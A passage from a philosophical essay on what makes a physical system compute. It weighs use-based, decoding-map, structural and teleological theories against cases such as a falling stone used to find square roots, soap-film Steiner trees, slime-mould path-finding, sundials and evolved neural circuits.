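The Phillips machine illustrates well how use can determine what something represents. It is weaker evidence that use determines whether something computes, unless one already accepts that computing is a kind of representing. Wiggershaus also argues that people must choose which features of a system to describe, and concludes that its computational structure depends on that choice. White criticised a similar step in Searle's argument, since people must also choose which features of an ice cube to describe, but the ice cube melts whatever they choose. Wiggershaus leaves open how far his theory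 applies to biological systems such as the brain.

### Computers that nobody constructed

People can use things that nobody designed for that use. Anderson points out that people cross rivers on fallen trees and once took canaries into coal mines to detect poisonous gas, though nobody would say that trees have the function of bridging rivers. He uses this to argue against the idea that a computer gets its function from its design. A silicon chip and a natural system such as DNA might evaluate the same logical function equally well. Only the chip was designed to do so, but in both cases somebody is using the system.

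*What does it mean for a system to compute?*, by David Wolpert and Jan Korbel, relaxes the requirement further. They define a computation through a *decoding map*, which translates the states of a physical system into the variables of an abstract machine. They use "decoding" more broadly than AR theory does, since their map covers the input and any intermediate steps as well as the output. Engineers choose the map for a constructed computer in advance and build the device around it, whereas a scientist has to find the map for a non-constructed computer, such as a cell, a brain or an ant colony. The distinction is not sharp, because someone who altered a natural turbulent flow to carry out a chosen computation would strictly have constructed a computer, even though most of it would still be a natural system.

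Wolpert and Korbel also imagine people discovering an alien computer with its instruction manual. No human built the computer, but people would know the correct decoding in advance from the manual. A defender of the strict version can say that the manual is correct because the aliens wrote it for a machine they had made, but no such manual exists for an ant colony.

If nothing settles which decoding to use, there may be too many to choose from. Wolpert and Korbel prove this for systems whose behaviour matches that of a universal Turing machine, which can run any program written on its tape along with the data. If we consider only the starting states that stand for one particular program plus some data, and use a map that translates only the data and the result, the system implements only that program. The same method works for every other program, so the system implements infinitely many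 computations.

Each of these maps uses different starting states, much as a laptop can run a chess program on Monday and a spreadsheet on Tuesday. The proof therefore does not show that a single run can count as two computations at once, which was the difficulty with the gate that computes both AND and OR. But Wolpert and Korbel add that systems that are not universal can often be decoded in many ways too. They consider it ill-posed to ask which computation is "the" one a system performs, and aim instead to identify all the computations it implements. On the strict version, that would be a list of what people could use the system for.

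### Design and use in four cases

Design and use do not always occur together. If a book falls onto a phone in an empty room and happens to press 7 × 8 =, nobody is using the phone, though engineers designed it to compute. Someone who finds Turner's colour-changing stones in a field could use them as a computer's memory, even though nobody designed them.

Defenders of the strict version disagree about the phone under the book. Preston would say that it computes, because its designers' assignment of digits still holds. The theories based on use imply that it does not. The strict version is compatible with both answers, since it allows the purpose to come from design, interpretation or use. Wolpert and Korbel disagree with both sides about the stones that nobody has found, because they hold that a suitable map is enough for computation.

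| Theory | Designed and used: a phone working out a bill | Designed but unused: the phone under the book | Used but not designed: stones serving as a memory | Neither: the same stones in an empty field | Decisive condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horsman and colleagues | Computes | Only a potential computer | Computes, once the user has a well-tested theory of the stones | Does not compute | Something actually encodes an input and decodes an output |
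| Anderson | Computes | Displays a capacity but does not compute | Computes | Does not compute | An agent uses the system to reach a computational goal |
| Fletcher | Computes | Does not compute | Computes, if the user can understand the encoding and test the theory | Does not compute | An agent with the right abilities encodes and decodes |
| Wiggershaus | Computes | Probably does not compute, since no agent encodes or decodes | Computes, once the user supplies a mapping and a function | Does not compute | Agents supply the structure, the mapping and the function |
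| Wolpert and Korbel | Computes | Computes, under the decoding that its designers chose | Computes | Computes, under any decoding that fits | A decoding map fits the system's behaviour |

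## Falling stones, shadows and soap films

The theories in the table differ on whether a falling stone computes when nobody is using it. The stone is a good test case because the physics is simple and people could use its fall to find square roots.

### A square root from a falling stone

Ignoring air resistance, a stone that drops from a height of h metres reaches the ground after t = √(2h/g) seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 metres per second squared. Suppose a woman on a tower wants the square root of a number x. She drops a stone from a height of x times 4.905 metres and times its fall. Then

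t = √(2 × 4.905x / 9.81) = √x,

so the time in seconds is her answer.

| Number x | Height of the drop | Time of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.905 m | 1.00 s |
| 2 | 9.81 m | 1.41 s |
| 3 | 14.715 m | 1.73 s |
| 4 | 19.62 m | 2.00 s |

If somebody has marked the tower every 4.905 metres, she doesn't need to multiply. Neither the marks nor the stopwatch can extract a root, so the fall is the essential step. The method is rather poor, because a timing error of 0.05 seconds could turn 1.41 into anything from 1.36 to 1.46, and finding √100 would take a tower 490.5 metres high.

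She could also square a number x by letting the stone drop for x seconds and dividing the distance in metres by 4.905. A drop of 19.62 metres in two seconds can therefore give her either the square root of 4 or the square of 2. As with the gate that computes either AND or OR, the fall does not determine which function she is using it for.

If frost loosens a similar stone from a ledge 19.62 metres up a cliff, with nobody nearby, it also takes 2.00 seconds to land. On the strict version, this fall is not a computation. Somebody chose the height of the tower stone's fall because she wanted the square root of 4, and she took the time as her answer, whereas nobody chose the height of the ledge or timed the stone that fell from it. The difference therefore lies in what people wanted and did, not in the stones.

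That is no objection in itself, since what makes a goal the winning one also lies outside the shot. But it limits what the word "computing" can explain. The woman's question explains why her stone started at 19.62 metres, but not why the fall took two seconds, which gravity explains equally well in both cases.

The stone cannot produce a wrong answer by itself, either. On the Moon, where g is about 1.62 m/s², a drop of 19.62 metres takes 4.92 seconds. Someone who used the tower's scale there would get 4.92 for √4, but the mistake would be in her encoding, since the stone would fall normally for the Moon.

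Schweizer and Jablonski (2013), in *Abstract Procedures and the Physical World*, give a different reason for denying that falling bodies compute. A falling body satisfies an equation, but an equation does not specify a procedure for working out its values. Someone finding √2 on paper might guess 1.5, divide 2 by the guess to get 1.333, and average the two to get 1.417, which is close to the true value of 1.414. Many other methods would work. Schweizer and Jablonski ask which algorithm the earth is supposed to be using when it obeys Kepler's laws of planetary motion, and nothing about its orbit favours one over another. They add that computer hardware obeys physical laws too, so if obeying a law were computing, the hardware would be carrying out another computation in addition to the one in its program, and it is unclear what anyone would learn from that.

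This argument does not depend on whether anyone is using the stone, so it also applies to the stone on the tower, which follows no step-by-step procedure either. It would exclude much analogue computing too, in which a continuously varying physical quantity stands for a number. Anyone who says that the woman computed √4 needs a looser idea of computing than executing an algorithm, and then has to explain why the stone on the cliff doesn't fit it.

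### Fitting a computation after the event

Many claims about natural computers come from choosing the computation after observing the result. As *When does a physical system compute?* describes, people start a physical process, declare at some point that it has finished, and compare its final state with its initial one. They then pick a calculation that would connect the two, and claim that a stone has evaluated the gravitational constant or that a soap bubble has solved a hard optimisation problem.

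Suppose a stone rolls down a hillside for 12 seconds and stops 37 metres from a tree. Someone could say that the 12 seconds stood for 1,369 and that the stone found its square root, 37. If the next stone also rolls for 12 seconds but stops 31 metres from the tree, the 12 seconds must now stand for 961. Each mapping works for one stone, but nobody could have chosen it without knowing where that stone would stop.

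Horsman and colleagues therefore propose a test. If someone needs the final state to decide which calculation the system has run, they have not used the system to predict anything, and it has not acted as a computer. The encoding and decoding must also stay the same from one run to the next. The woman on the tower passes this test because she can fix her scale in advance, use it for numbers she has never tried, and learn something when the stone lands.

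Passing the test takes more than finding a formula that fits. Schweizer and Jablonski show that Putnam's trick with the rock also works for continuous processes. If a wall is never in the same condition twice, each minute of its history can stand for one second of a fall from 19.62 metres. Its condition after one minute then stands for a height of 14.715 metres, after a minute and a half for about 8.58 metres, and after two minutes for the ground. Under this mapping, the wall obeys the law of falling bodies. But whoever writes the mapping has to calculate the whole fall first, whereas anyone can measure the height of a real stone without knowing the law.

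Schweizer and Jablonski draw a weaker conclusion from such cases than Horsman and colleagues. They agree that a mapping made after the event adds no new knowledge, but they think this makes it useless rather than false. In their view, all physical computation depends on an observer's interpretation, and it makes sense to ask which interpretations are worth having. They want a computer to be automatic and reliable, to handle many different inputs, and to have starting states that people can set and final states they can detect.

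Whichever conclusion is right, the test does not distinguish the tower from the cliff. The rule "divide the height by 4.905, and the time in seconds is the square root" was equally true of the stone on the cliff, and someone could have chosen it before the stone landed. The test excludes the arbitrary mappings that made Putnam's rock look absurd, but this mapping isn't arbitrary. The strict version can therefore exclude the stone on the cliff only by requiring that someone actually design, interpret or use the system.

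Gravell and Gruner (2018) make a more demanding form of this claim in *On More or Less Appropriate Notions of 'Computation'*. They count a process as a computation only if it serves a recognisable purpose, has an input and output that a competent observer can understand, and tells its user something new. They consider a farmer who "programs" a field with fertiliser, so that seeds are the input and crops are the output. They accept that this might count if other people could find the interpretation plausible, but they think the field lacks surprise, since the farmer wants a harvest rather than an answer.

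The demand for surprise is too strong if it applies to every run. A shopkeeper who tests a new till with 2 + 2 already knows the answer, but the till surely computes it. It would be enough to require that people *could* use the system to find out things they don't know.

### Soap films

Soap films are supposed to solve the problem of connecting a set of points with the shortest possible total length of line, adding junctions where this helps. Mathematicians call the solution a minimal Steiner tree. To find it with soap, one fixes pins between two parallel plates, dips the plates in soapy water and lifts them out. A film stretches between the pins, and surface tension reduces its area. The film has the same height everywhere, equal to the gap between the plates, so reducing its area also reduces its length.

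*Solving the brachistochrone and other variational problems with soap films* (2010) describes the simplest case, in which three sheets of film run from three pins to a shared edge, where they meet at angles of 120°. If the pins form a triangle with sides of 10 centimetres, the sheets have a total length of about 17.3 centimetres, compared with 20 centimetres for joining the pins along two sides of the triangle.

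The soap film is a better candidate for a computer than the stone on the hillside, because the experimenter decides where to put the pins before the film forms and reads the answer by tracing the film, using the same rule each time. But the answer may be wrong. If four pins stand at the corners of a 5-by-4-centimetre rectangle, the film can form two Y-shaped junctions joined by a short link, which can run parallel to either pair of sides.

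| Direction of the link | Total length |
|---|---|
| Parallel to the 5 cm sides | 5 + 4√3 ≈ 11.93 cm |
| Parallel to the 4 cm sides | 4 + 5√3 ≈ 12.66 cm |

All the angles are 120° in both networks, and any small shift of the junctions would make either one longer. A film that forms the longer network will therefore stay there. This network is a local minimum, shorter than all its near neighbours but not the shortest of all. *An Evolver program for weighted Steiner trees* (2020) notes that equilibrium guarantees only a local minimum.

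People have hoped that soap could solve hard computational problems because finding a minimal Steiner tree is NP-hard. No known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, and an efficient method would also solve many other difficult problems. Aaronson (2005), in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, discusses a paper that argued that such a method must exist because soap bubbles find the tree quickly and an ordinary computer can simulate them. Aaronson also quotes someone who offered a "gentleman's bet" that nobody could cite an experiment in which soap failed to find the true minimum.

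Aaronson tried it and sometimes found triangular bubbles, which can't occur in a Steiner tree. Dutta, Khastgir and Roy later used pins of different diameters to produce stable six-pin films that were not minimal (*Steiner trees and spanning trees in six-pin soap films*, 2008).

Horsman and colleagues regard a film that gets stuck as a computer with a bug, caused by its users relying on too simple a theory of soap. That seems right about the users, but nothing has gone wrong in the film itself, because surface tension acts in the same way whether the result is 11.93 or 12.66 centimetres. The experimenter can't save the computation by saying afterwards that the film was computing a local minimum, since that would be choosing the computation after seeing the result. But if another experimenter set out to find local minima, the same film would give a correct answer.

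### Slime moulds

*Physarum polycephalum* is a slime mould, a single giant cell with many nuclei. It spreads in search of food and forms a network of tubes. Unlike soap, it is alive, but researchers have used it for similar problems. *Physarum Can Compute Shortest Paths* (2011) recounts the best-known experiment, from 2000, in which Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth covered a maze with pieces of the mould and put oatmeal at two points. After a few hours, the mould had withdrawn from everywhere except the shortest path between those points. In a later experiment, researchers arranged food in the pattern of the towns around Tokyo and compared the mould's network with the region's railways.

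A mathematical model shows how this could happen without any part of the mould comparing routes. It treats the tubes as an electrical network in which a fixed amount of current flows from one food source to the other. If x is the width of a tube and q is the flow through it, the width changes at the rate

|q| − x.

A tube therefore widens if its flow is greater than its width, and narrows if its flow is smaller.

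Suppose two tubes connect the food, one twice as long as the other, and both start with a width of 0.5. The longer tube has twice the resistance, so one third of the flow goes through it and two thirds through the shorter tube. The shorter tube widens because its flow, 0.67, is greater than its width, and the longer one narrows. This sends even more of the flow through the shorter tube, until the longer one disappears. *Physarum Can Compute Shortest Paths* proves that, in the model, only the shortest path remains in any network that has a single shortest path.

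The proof is about the equations, and real moulds are less dependable. For *When the path is never shortest*, Mayne (2017) made a small floor plan of a two-bedroom flat, with an oat flake in each room. Light, which slime moulds avoid, shone through the walls and hallways, while the rooms stayed dark. The mould took a different route in each of three trials. In one, it took an optimal route, but in another it doubled back and covered 2,060 millimetres, about 15 per cent more than the shortest route of 1,795. It also never stopped, so someone had to decide when it had finished. Mayne connects this with the purpose that the experimenters had imposed on its foraging.

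Bonifaci, Facca and colleagues (2020), in *Physarum-Inspired Multi-Commodity Flow Dynamics*, prove further results about such equations but say that the slime mould "does not compute". They base this on Horsman and colleagues' definition of computing. The mould's solutions depend on how much food it gets and where it starts, and are only approximately optimal. Horsman and colleagues are less definite, and group the mould with the liquid-crystal display as a possible computer that nobody understands well enough to trust with larger problems.

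Mayne's results count against using slime moulds as route planners. They show less about whether a mould computes anything for itself, because an organism looking for food has no obvious need for the shortest path. Still, a mould can fail to find food, whereas nothing counts as failure for a falling stone.

### Tree shadows and sundials

A tree's shadow moves across the ground during the day, and people can estimate the time from it. Abbott, in *If a tree casts a shadow is it telling the time?*, argues that a physical process is a computation only when people use it to do some of their thinking outside their heads. Growing rings is not in itself a computation, but if people use the rings to count years, Abbott says, the tree has performed one. Similarly, he considers an electronic computer "just an arena within which electrons are moving about" unless somebody understands it as doing some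 mental work.

Abbott compares this with the old question of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. The tree produces sound waves either way, but without a listener nobody experiences a sound. This answers the old question well because it separates two things the word "sound" can mean, but it doesn't show which of them is more like computing. Someone who thinks computing is like the sound waves can accept everything Abbott says about trees and listeners.

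The title's question is similarly ambiguous. "Telling" the time can mean informing somebody of it or just indicating it. The shadow's position depends on the time whether or not anyone looks.

A sundial is a much better instrument than a tree, although Abbott thinks that moving from one to the other was probably not a very significant step. The shadow of an upright trunk points in the same direction at noon all year, but at other hours its direction changes with the seasons. The rod of a well-made sundial is parallel to the earth's axis, so its shadow falls along the same line at three o'clock in June as in December. If the plate is at right angles to the rod, the shadow moves 15° every hour, so a shadow 45° past the noon line means three in the afternoon. The maker has arranged the materials so that the same simple decoding works every day.

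A sundial in an empty garden is therefore a harder case than a tree in a forest. Preston emphasizes what designers once assigned, which suggests that the sundial still tells the time, because its hour lines keep the meaning its maker gave them. On Abbott's view, it tells the time only when somebody looks at it. Both would say that a tree in a forest with no people only casts a shadow.

The sundial and the tree may not compute, even when somebody is using them. The woman on the tower started with a number and used the falling stone to get another, but nobody gives a sundial an input. The sun's position acts on it directly, and people read the result, as they read a thermometer. On the theory of Horsman and colleagues, this looks like measurement, because nobody has encoded a problem in the instrument. Tree rings are similar, but they also show that people can start to use a process long after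 it has ended. Someone who counts 200 rings has not fitted the rule to the result, because the rule "one ring a year" was available before she started counting. Fitting a computation to a process after the event is suspect, but using the process after the event is not.

### The case for computing in nature

Researchers in natural computing study computation in physical, chemical and living systems, and many of them think that the strict version describes people's use of nature instead of nature itself. The falling stone gives them a good argument. The woman could use it to find roots only because the time of a fall already varies with the square root of the height, a relation she discovered. A river carries logs downstream whether or not a timber company uses it for transport. If the stone likewise does the same thing with or without her, it seems arbitrary to say that it computes only when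 she is there.

*Typologies of Computation viewed through the Prism of Computational Models* (2013) develops this idea into a general view. Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic define computing as information processing and hold that information always needs a physical form, so changes in that form are computation at the most basic level. Designed computers are a special case, in which people use the computation already going on in matter. The physicist Stephen Wolfram goes as far as saying that all processes, natural or artificial, "can be viewed as computations".

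Like Horsman and colleagues, Gravell and Gruner find this view empty, because it would make "computer" a synonym for "everything". They also note that people once described the universe as a giant clockwork, and suspect that each age compares the universe to its own latest machine.

A claim can apply to everything and still be informative, as the discovery that all ordinary objects are made of atoms was, so the complaint about emptiness is not quite fair. Calling the stone's fall a computation is informative if it adds something to the equation for how long the fall takes. A physicist who claims that space and time are made of discrete cells that update by a fixed rule adds a claim that could be wrong. Someone who says that the stone "computes" its landing time and then gives the usual formula adds nothing to the formula. Searle's example of a nail that supposedly computes how far to go into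 the board is a case of the same kind.

Zenil (2012) makes a more selective proposal in *What is Nature-like Computation?*, treating computing as a matter of degree. On this view, a system resembles a computer to the extent that it can be programmed, meaning that different inputs make it behave differently. Something that always gives the same output, or returns every input unchanged, is not a computer. The proposal does not depend on who made the system, and Zenil points out that some extremely simple systems can run any program even though nobody designed them as computers. One is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each either on or off and change according to their own state and the states of their two neighbours.

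A falling stone would presumably score only slightly above zero, since its landing time depends on its height but there is little else one can get it to do. That is a sensible result. However, Zenil describes the central question as whether one can program a system to behave "in a desired way". If somebody must have the desire, the measure depends on users after all. If the phrase only means that the system *could* serve many desires, the measure describes a capacity that a system has whether or not anyone uses it.

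### Two structural definitions from 2026

Witte's *Computation as Organisation* (January 2026) defines computation without mentioning users, symbols or instructions. On this definition, a system computes when relations among its parts persist, or recover after a disturbance, and so continue to limit what it can do next. If R is the state of the system and I(R) the relations that matter, I(R) must stay roughly the same as R changes. Maintaining these relations takes a continuing supply of energy. Witte rejects pancomputationalism because many things change without restoring anything, but accepts that lifeless systems can compute for a while.

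The falling stone fails this test because it does not return to its course after a gust pushes it off. A candle flame seems to pass, since its heat melts more wax for it to burn and it recovers its shape after a light puff of air. The definition therefore excludes some systems, but it may pick out the wrong ones. Recovering from a disturbance is a good description of what keeps a flame or a cell going, but why this should be called computing is much less obvious. The definition also loses the ordinary idea of a wrong answer. Witte defines an error as a failure to preserve the relevant relations, so a Pentium chip that reliably gets the same division wrong has made no error in this sense.

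Witte also admits that the definition does not determine where one organised system ends and another begins. Experimenters have to find the boundaries by disturbing things and seeing what recovers, so the result depends partly on what they choose to disturb. People still have a smaller role than in the strict version, because their choices affect which relations they discover but don't make those relations recover.

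The other proposal is closer to the usual idea of computing. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (Dehghani, July 2026) starts from the same equation as the two-state automaton. It adds that the groups of physical states must be far enough apart to remain distinguishable despite noise. For example, if noise can shift a voltage by 0.5 volts, more than 1 volt must separate the group that stands for 0 from the group that stands for 1. Each group must also lead reliably to the right next group.

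Dehghani says that a system computes autonomously only if it also has an internal state that selects what happens to the system next. The main example is a droplet bouncing on a vibrating bath of liquid. Each bounce makes waves, which store a record of where the droplet has been and steer it as it moves. Experimenters found that if they shifted the timing of the bounces by half a cycle, the droplet went back along its path and erased the waves. The droplet and its waves can therefore write, store, read and erase information, rather like a Turing machine. But they don't compute autonomously, because the experimenters decide when to erase. Dehghani suggests adding a detector that would trigger the shift whenever the waves became strong enough.

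A thrown rock does not compute its path, according to Dehghani, because it lacks robust states that stand for the steps of a computation. Billiard balls can compute if someone arranges them so that their collisions act as logic gates, but a ball that is merely rolling is not a gate. Dehghani's criterion does not require a user. Dehghani and Caterina (2023), in *Physical Computing*, had already criticized the mechanistic account for resorting to teleology, and the new criterion is meant to avoid it.

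It does not entirely succeed, because even a falling stone meets the basic conditions for *some* rule. Suppose we check a stone every three seconds, and call its state A if it is falling and between 1 and 40 metres up, and B if it is on the ground. A stone in A will always be in B at the next check, since a fall from 40 metres takes less than 2.9 seconds, and a stone in B will stay there. A and B are clearly separated, and a breeze makes no difference. The stone therefore reliably implements the rule "A becomes B, and B stays B". It is not autonomous, because nothing in it selects its next operation. But a geyser may be autonomous, since the heat and pressure of its own water determine when it switches from filling to erupting.

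Dehghani could accept these results, and already accepts that a controller that switches back and forth at every step is autonomous, although what it computes is trivial. One could then exclude stones and geysers by requiring a richer set of states and operations. This requirement would still be purely structural, so purpose would be unnecessary for deciding *whether* something computes, but someone would have to decide how rich the set must be.

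But Dehghani excludes the rock for a different reason, which is that its motion does not preserve transitions in a way that supports "the intended abstract process". Similarly, Dehghani lists ways an implementation can fail, such as when noise makes two "intended" states indistinguishable. If "intended" refers to somebody's intentions, then the choice of abstract states again depends on purpose. If it loosely means whatever process the states happen to follow, then the falling stone implements its two-state rule and has to count as computing something.

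It is even harder to decide *which* computation a system performs without appealing to purpose. Like Chalmers's conditions, Dehghani's hold equally well whether we read the logic gate as AND or as OR, and they give no reason to call the short-circuited adder broken.

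## Whether evolution can supply the purpose

Nobody designed the eye or specified its function. If eyes compute even when nobody interprets them, their purpose must come from something other than a designer or an interpreter. On the wide version of the teleological account, it would come from evolution or the organism's own goals. Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account develops this idea in the most detail.

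### Piccinini's definition

In 2007, Piccinini defined computation in terms of strings, which left out analogue machines. Coelho Mollo explains in *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?* that Piccinini later broadened the definition to cover all kinds of computers. Under the broader definition, a physical system computes if it is a mechanism with the teleological function of manipulating medium-independent vehicles according to a rule.

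- A mechanism is a set of organised parts that together produce some effect. The water cycle is a mechanism, although it isn't for anything.
- Vehicles are the things the mechanism works on, such as the voltages in a phone or the beads on an abacus.
- A rule is a mapping from inputs, and sometimes the mechanism's internal states, to outputs. The mechanism has to act in accordance with the rule but need not contain a copy of it.
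- Vehicles are medium-independent if the rule depends only on how they can vary. A binary digit needs two states to which the mechanism responds differently. Two voltages will do, and so will the presence and absence of a beer can.

In *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*, Fuentes repeats Piccinini's mousetrap example. A mousetrap can use a spring, or a laser that triggers a falling cage, but either way it has to work on mice, so its vehicles are not medium-independent.

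Piccinini defines a function of a type of thing as a regular contribution it makes to a goal of organisms (2020, quoted by Fuentes). Survival and reproduction are objective goals, which an organism has whether or not it wants anything. People also have subjective goals, such as splitting a restaurant bill fairly. A calculator therefore gets its function by serving the goals of the people who make and use it, and an eye by helping the animal survive.

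The early stages of vision are a good candidate for natural computing. According to David Marr's theory, they find the edges of objects by locating the steepest changes in brightness, a calculation that doesn't require nerve cells. If the brightness at six neighbouring points is 10, 10, 12, 18, 20 and 20, the differences between neighbours are 0, 2, 6, 2 and 0, and the differences between those are 2, 4, −4 and −2. The change from positive to negative marks the steepest step, from 12 to 18, which is the likely edge.

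| System | Teleological function | Could the vehicles be of any suitable material? | Does it compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | None | Does not arise | No |
| Stomach | Digesting food | No, it has to work on food | No |
| Mousetrap | Catching mice | No, it has to work on mice | No |
| Calculator | Doing arithmetic | Yes | Yes |
| Early visual system | Finding where brightness changes most steeply | Yes | Yes, if Marr's theory is right |

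The requirement that computation follow a rule matters less. Piccinini uses it to exclude genuine random-number generators, but Shagrir points out that almost everything in nature follows some rule.

### Stomachs, galaxies and locks

Shagrir doubts that the definition excludes as much as it seems to. One can describe what happens in a stomach abstractly, without mentioning food or acid, so the stomach has medium-independent properties too. Piccinini can say only that having them is not the stomach's function. But if some abstract pattern in the stomach, such as a tendency to return to equilibrium, turned out to matter for the animal's health, the definition might count the stomach as a computer, which Shagrir thinks would be wrong.

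A defender can reply that the pattern would matter only because it helped break down food, so a full description of its function would still mention food. If the pattern helped in some other way, such as by controlling when the animal felt hungry, calling it a computation would no longer seem absurd.

Shagrir also asks why avoiding collapse can't be a goal of a galaxy if survival is a goal of an animal. Galaxies even produce new stars. Piccinini's definition mentions only the goals of organisms, but that excludes galaxies by fiat unless there is a reason why organisms have goals and galaxies do not.

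Fuentes discusses another awkward case, raised by Corey Maley. A cylinder lock responds only to the pattern cut into a key, so it seems to compute a function that gives 1 for the right pattern and 0 for every other. Fuentes answers that a lock that responded to anything other than shape would not be a cylinder lock. This doesn't show that the lock fails to compute, since a silicon adder that ran on water would not be a silicon adder either, and silicon adders compute. A better answer is that the lock's job is to keep a door shut, which takes a solid bolt, and telling keys apart is only part of that job. In an electronic lock, a chip does that part, and the chip does compute.

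### Can anything evolve to compute?

Coelho Mollo found a puzzle at the centre of the account. The definition of a computation leaves out materials, but an organ's functions come from its effects, which depend on its materials.

A fish might have a circuit of nerve cells that makes it turn away whenever the light on one side suddenly dims. Earlier fish with this circuit escaped predators because particular cells released particular chemicals, which made particular muscles contract. So evolution seems to have given the circuit the function of releasing those chemicals at the right moment, not of computing anything. Appealing to the fish's present goals doesn't help, because the circuit still helps the fish survive by releasing the same chemicals.

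One response is that the circuit's function is to transform physical quantities in a regular way. Coelho Mollo objects that thermometers, simple thermostats and cell membranes have functions of this kind, so they would all compute. Specifying the quantities would exclude them, but then a silicon chip and a brain could never perform the same computation, because they work on different quantities. Dropping purposes altogether would remove the conflict, but Piccinini needs them to explain miscomputation and to explain why a laptop, which also reliably produces heat, is a computer rather than a heater.

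Coelho Mollo's own solution begins with designed computers, where the puzzle is easy to solve. Engineers start from a plan that specifies logic gates and memory, then look for materials that fit it. Two machines made of different materials can contribute equally well to their users' goals, apart from differences in speed, size and energy use.

For brains, Coelho Mollo relies on functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on the pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts, not on their materials. If someone replaced nerve cells with other components that kept the same pattern and the same connections to the senses and muscles, the animal would behave as before and survive equally well. He concludes that the pattern gives the brain its function. He cites David Papineau's similar remark about pain, that natural selection "does not mind, so to speak, about the internal physics".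 A stomach is different because any replacement would still have to break down food.

Coelho Mollo accepts that this solution depends on functionalism, which many philosophers reject. But the solution may require only that a silicon replacement for the fish's circuit would still turn the fish away from a shadow. Critics of functionalism usually doubt that a silicon copy of a brain would understand or feel anything, and the replacement circuit would turn the fish away whether or not it felt anything.

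What made the difference to survival depends on what would have happened with other materials, not just on which materials evolution tried. Biologists say that white fur helps Arctic foxes because it is hard to see against snow, even though it never competed with white plastic. Similarly, all the fish that escaped had nerve cells, and evolution never tried silicon. Their history therefore cannot show that other materials would have worked, but it also does not show that being made of nerve cells was what made the difference.

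The drawback of the weaker premise is that it applies to more than minds. Certain cells in the pancreas release insulin when blood sugar rises. Some people with diabetes now wear a glucose sensor and a pump, with a small computer that works out the dose. The pump must still deliver insulin, but a silicon chip can control the dose. By the same reasoning as before, the pancreas cells have a function of computing the dose, although few people would say that the pancreas thinks. The argument about replacing parts therefore admits cases that Coelho Mollo's appeal to functionalism about minds excludes.

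Fuentes proposes a solution that does not mention minds. A program may help an engineer design durable structures, but durable structures are the goal, and the program's function is to calculate. Since the same digital operations can serve many goals, Fuentes concludes that performing them is the machine's function. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't solve the puzzle, because pumping blood also serves many goals and is not medium-independent.

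### Ancestors, goals and self-maintenance

Piccinini holds that evolution explains how animals came to have brains but does not give brains their functions. Shagrir reports that Piccinini rejects the selected-effect theory because he thinks what a system computes depends on its present causal powers, so a brain that came into existence spontaneously would also compute.

The two theories differ on new organs. Suppose a mutation gives one fish the circuit that responds to shadows. On the selected-effect theory, the circuit has no function in that fish, because no earlier circuit helped any fish to survive. Its descendants' circuits acquire the function later, even if they work in the same way. On Piccinini's theory, the circuit computes as soon as it makes a regular contribution to survival. The same is true of the circuit in an exact copy of a fish produced by lightning. But the laptop that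 lightning assembled in a scrapyard does not compute on his theory, because it contributes to nobody's goals until someone finds it.

The selected-effect theory does better with organs that have stopped being useful. In an aquarium without predators, the circuit contributes nothing to survival, but it would be odd to say the circuit has lost its function. Piccinini can reply that his definition concerns types of organ, and that circuits of this type still help fish elsewhere. That reply would fail if every fish of the species lived in such an aquarium. Coelho Mollo does not choose between the theories, because the mechanistic account needs only some objective theory of functions. He notes that they may explain different things, one why an organ exists and the other how it works now.

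Piccinini's theory still has to explain why survival counts as a goal. The organisational approach tries to do so without appealing to history. *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* (Cuciniello, 2026) traces the approach to Immanuel Kant's idea that the parts of an organism produce and maintain one another. For example, the heart pumps blood that feeds the body's cells, and some of those cells repair the heart. A part's function, on this view, is what it contributes to the organisation on which its own existence depends. This suggests an answer to Shagrir about galaxies, because stars do not maintain one another. But new stars do form from the remains of old ones, so the difference is partly one of degree.

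Cuciniello discusses Teufel's objection to the idea that an organism maintains *itself*. If an animal is just the sum of its parts, replacing some of its cells makes it a different animal. The earlier animal then produces the later one, which is ordinary cause and effect. But if it remains the same animal, it seems to cause itself. The natural answer is that the organisation stays the same while the parts change. Cuciniello concludes that a minimal version of the approach, based on a stable organisation, reconciles purposes with ordinary causes.

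Cuciniello thinks this version has too narrow an idea of what organisms aim at. It covers the fish's escape from predators, but it is hard to see how it could cover a circuit for courtship, which may do nothing to maintain the fish and even put it in danger. Taken alone, this version would imply that the escape circuit has the function of computing and the courtship circuit does not, even if the two work in the same way. A broader version also covers development and other changes that organisms regulate, but Cuciniello finds it harder to state in terms of ordinary causes.

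### Design without a designer

Biologists often speak of organisms as if natural selection had designed them. Cuciniello explains that on the strongest reading of this language, evolution sets a norm for each kind of organism, so a goat born with two legs is defective, even if it survives, because goats are supposed to have four.

Critics can object that this is only a metaphor. A designer has an idea of the result beforehand and rejects attempts that do not match it, but nobody had an idea of a goat before goats evolved. Even the experimenters who evolved a computing device from a liquid-crystal display chose its task, while nobody chose what would help goats to survive. The philosopher Carl Craver, whom Coelho Mollo quotes, holds that the causal structure of the world "does not ground talk of goals, purposes, and preferential states".

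Coelho Mollo replies that functions play an important part in the explanations of mature biological sciences, so the burden of proof is on the sceptic. This argument is weak by itself, because biologists also speak of selfish genes without believing that genes have motives. A stronger reply restates the claim about purpose without the metaphor. Saying that the fish's circuit is *for* detecting sudden dimming means that fish have such circuits today because earlier ones detected it. That claim is true or false whatever anyone thinks, so Papineau's qualifier "so to speak" is unnecessary.

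The restatement also allows for malfunction. A damaged circuit that does not respond when the light dims has failed at its job, as a diseased heart can. This is a weaker sense of error than a wrong answer in an exam, because nobody has broken a rule that anyone accepted. But the wide version requires only a difference between failing at one job and succeeding at another, and evolutionary history can provide that.

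### Replacing purposes with perspectives

Dewhurst accepts most of the mechanistic account but thinks it can do without teleological functions. He thinks Piccinini's version is circular, because scientists have to know what a circuit computes to find out how it contributes to survival, but they have to know that contribution, which is its function, to find out what it computes. The circle is less of a problem for hearts, because anyone can see roughly what a heart does. But the problem is about how scientists find functions, and a circuit could have a function that nobody was in a position to find. In practice, scientists can start with a rough guess about either the function or the computation and use it to improve their guess about the other.

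Dewhurst replaces purposes with Craver's idea of an explanatory perspective. Someone explaining circulation treats the heart as a pump, while someone explaining why an infant's breathing keeps time with its mother's heartbeat may treat her heart as a metronome. Similarly, a mechanism has the function of computing when describing it as computing helps to explain something.

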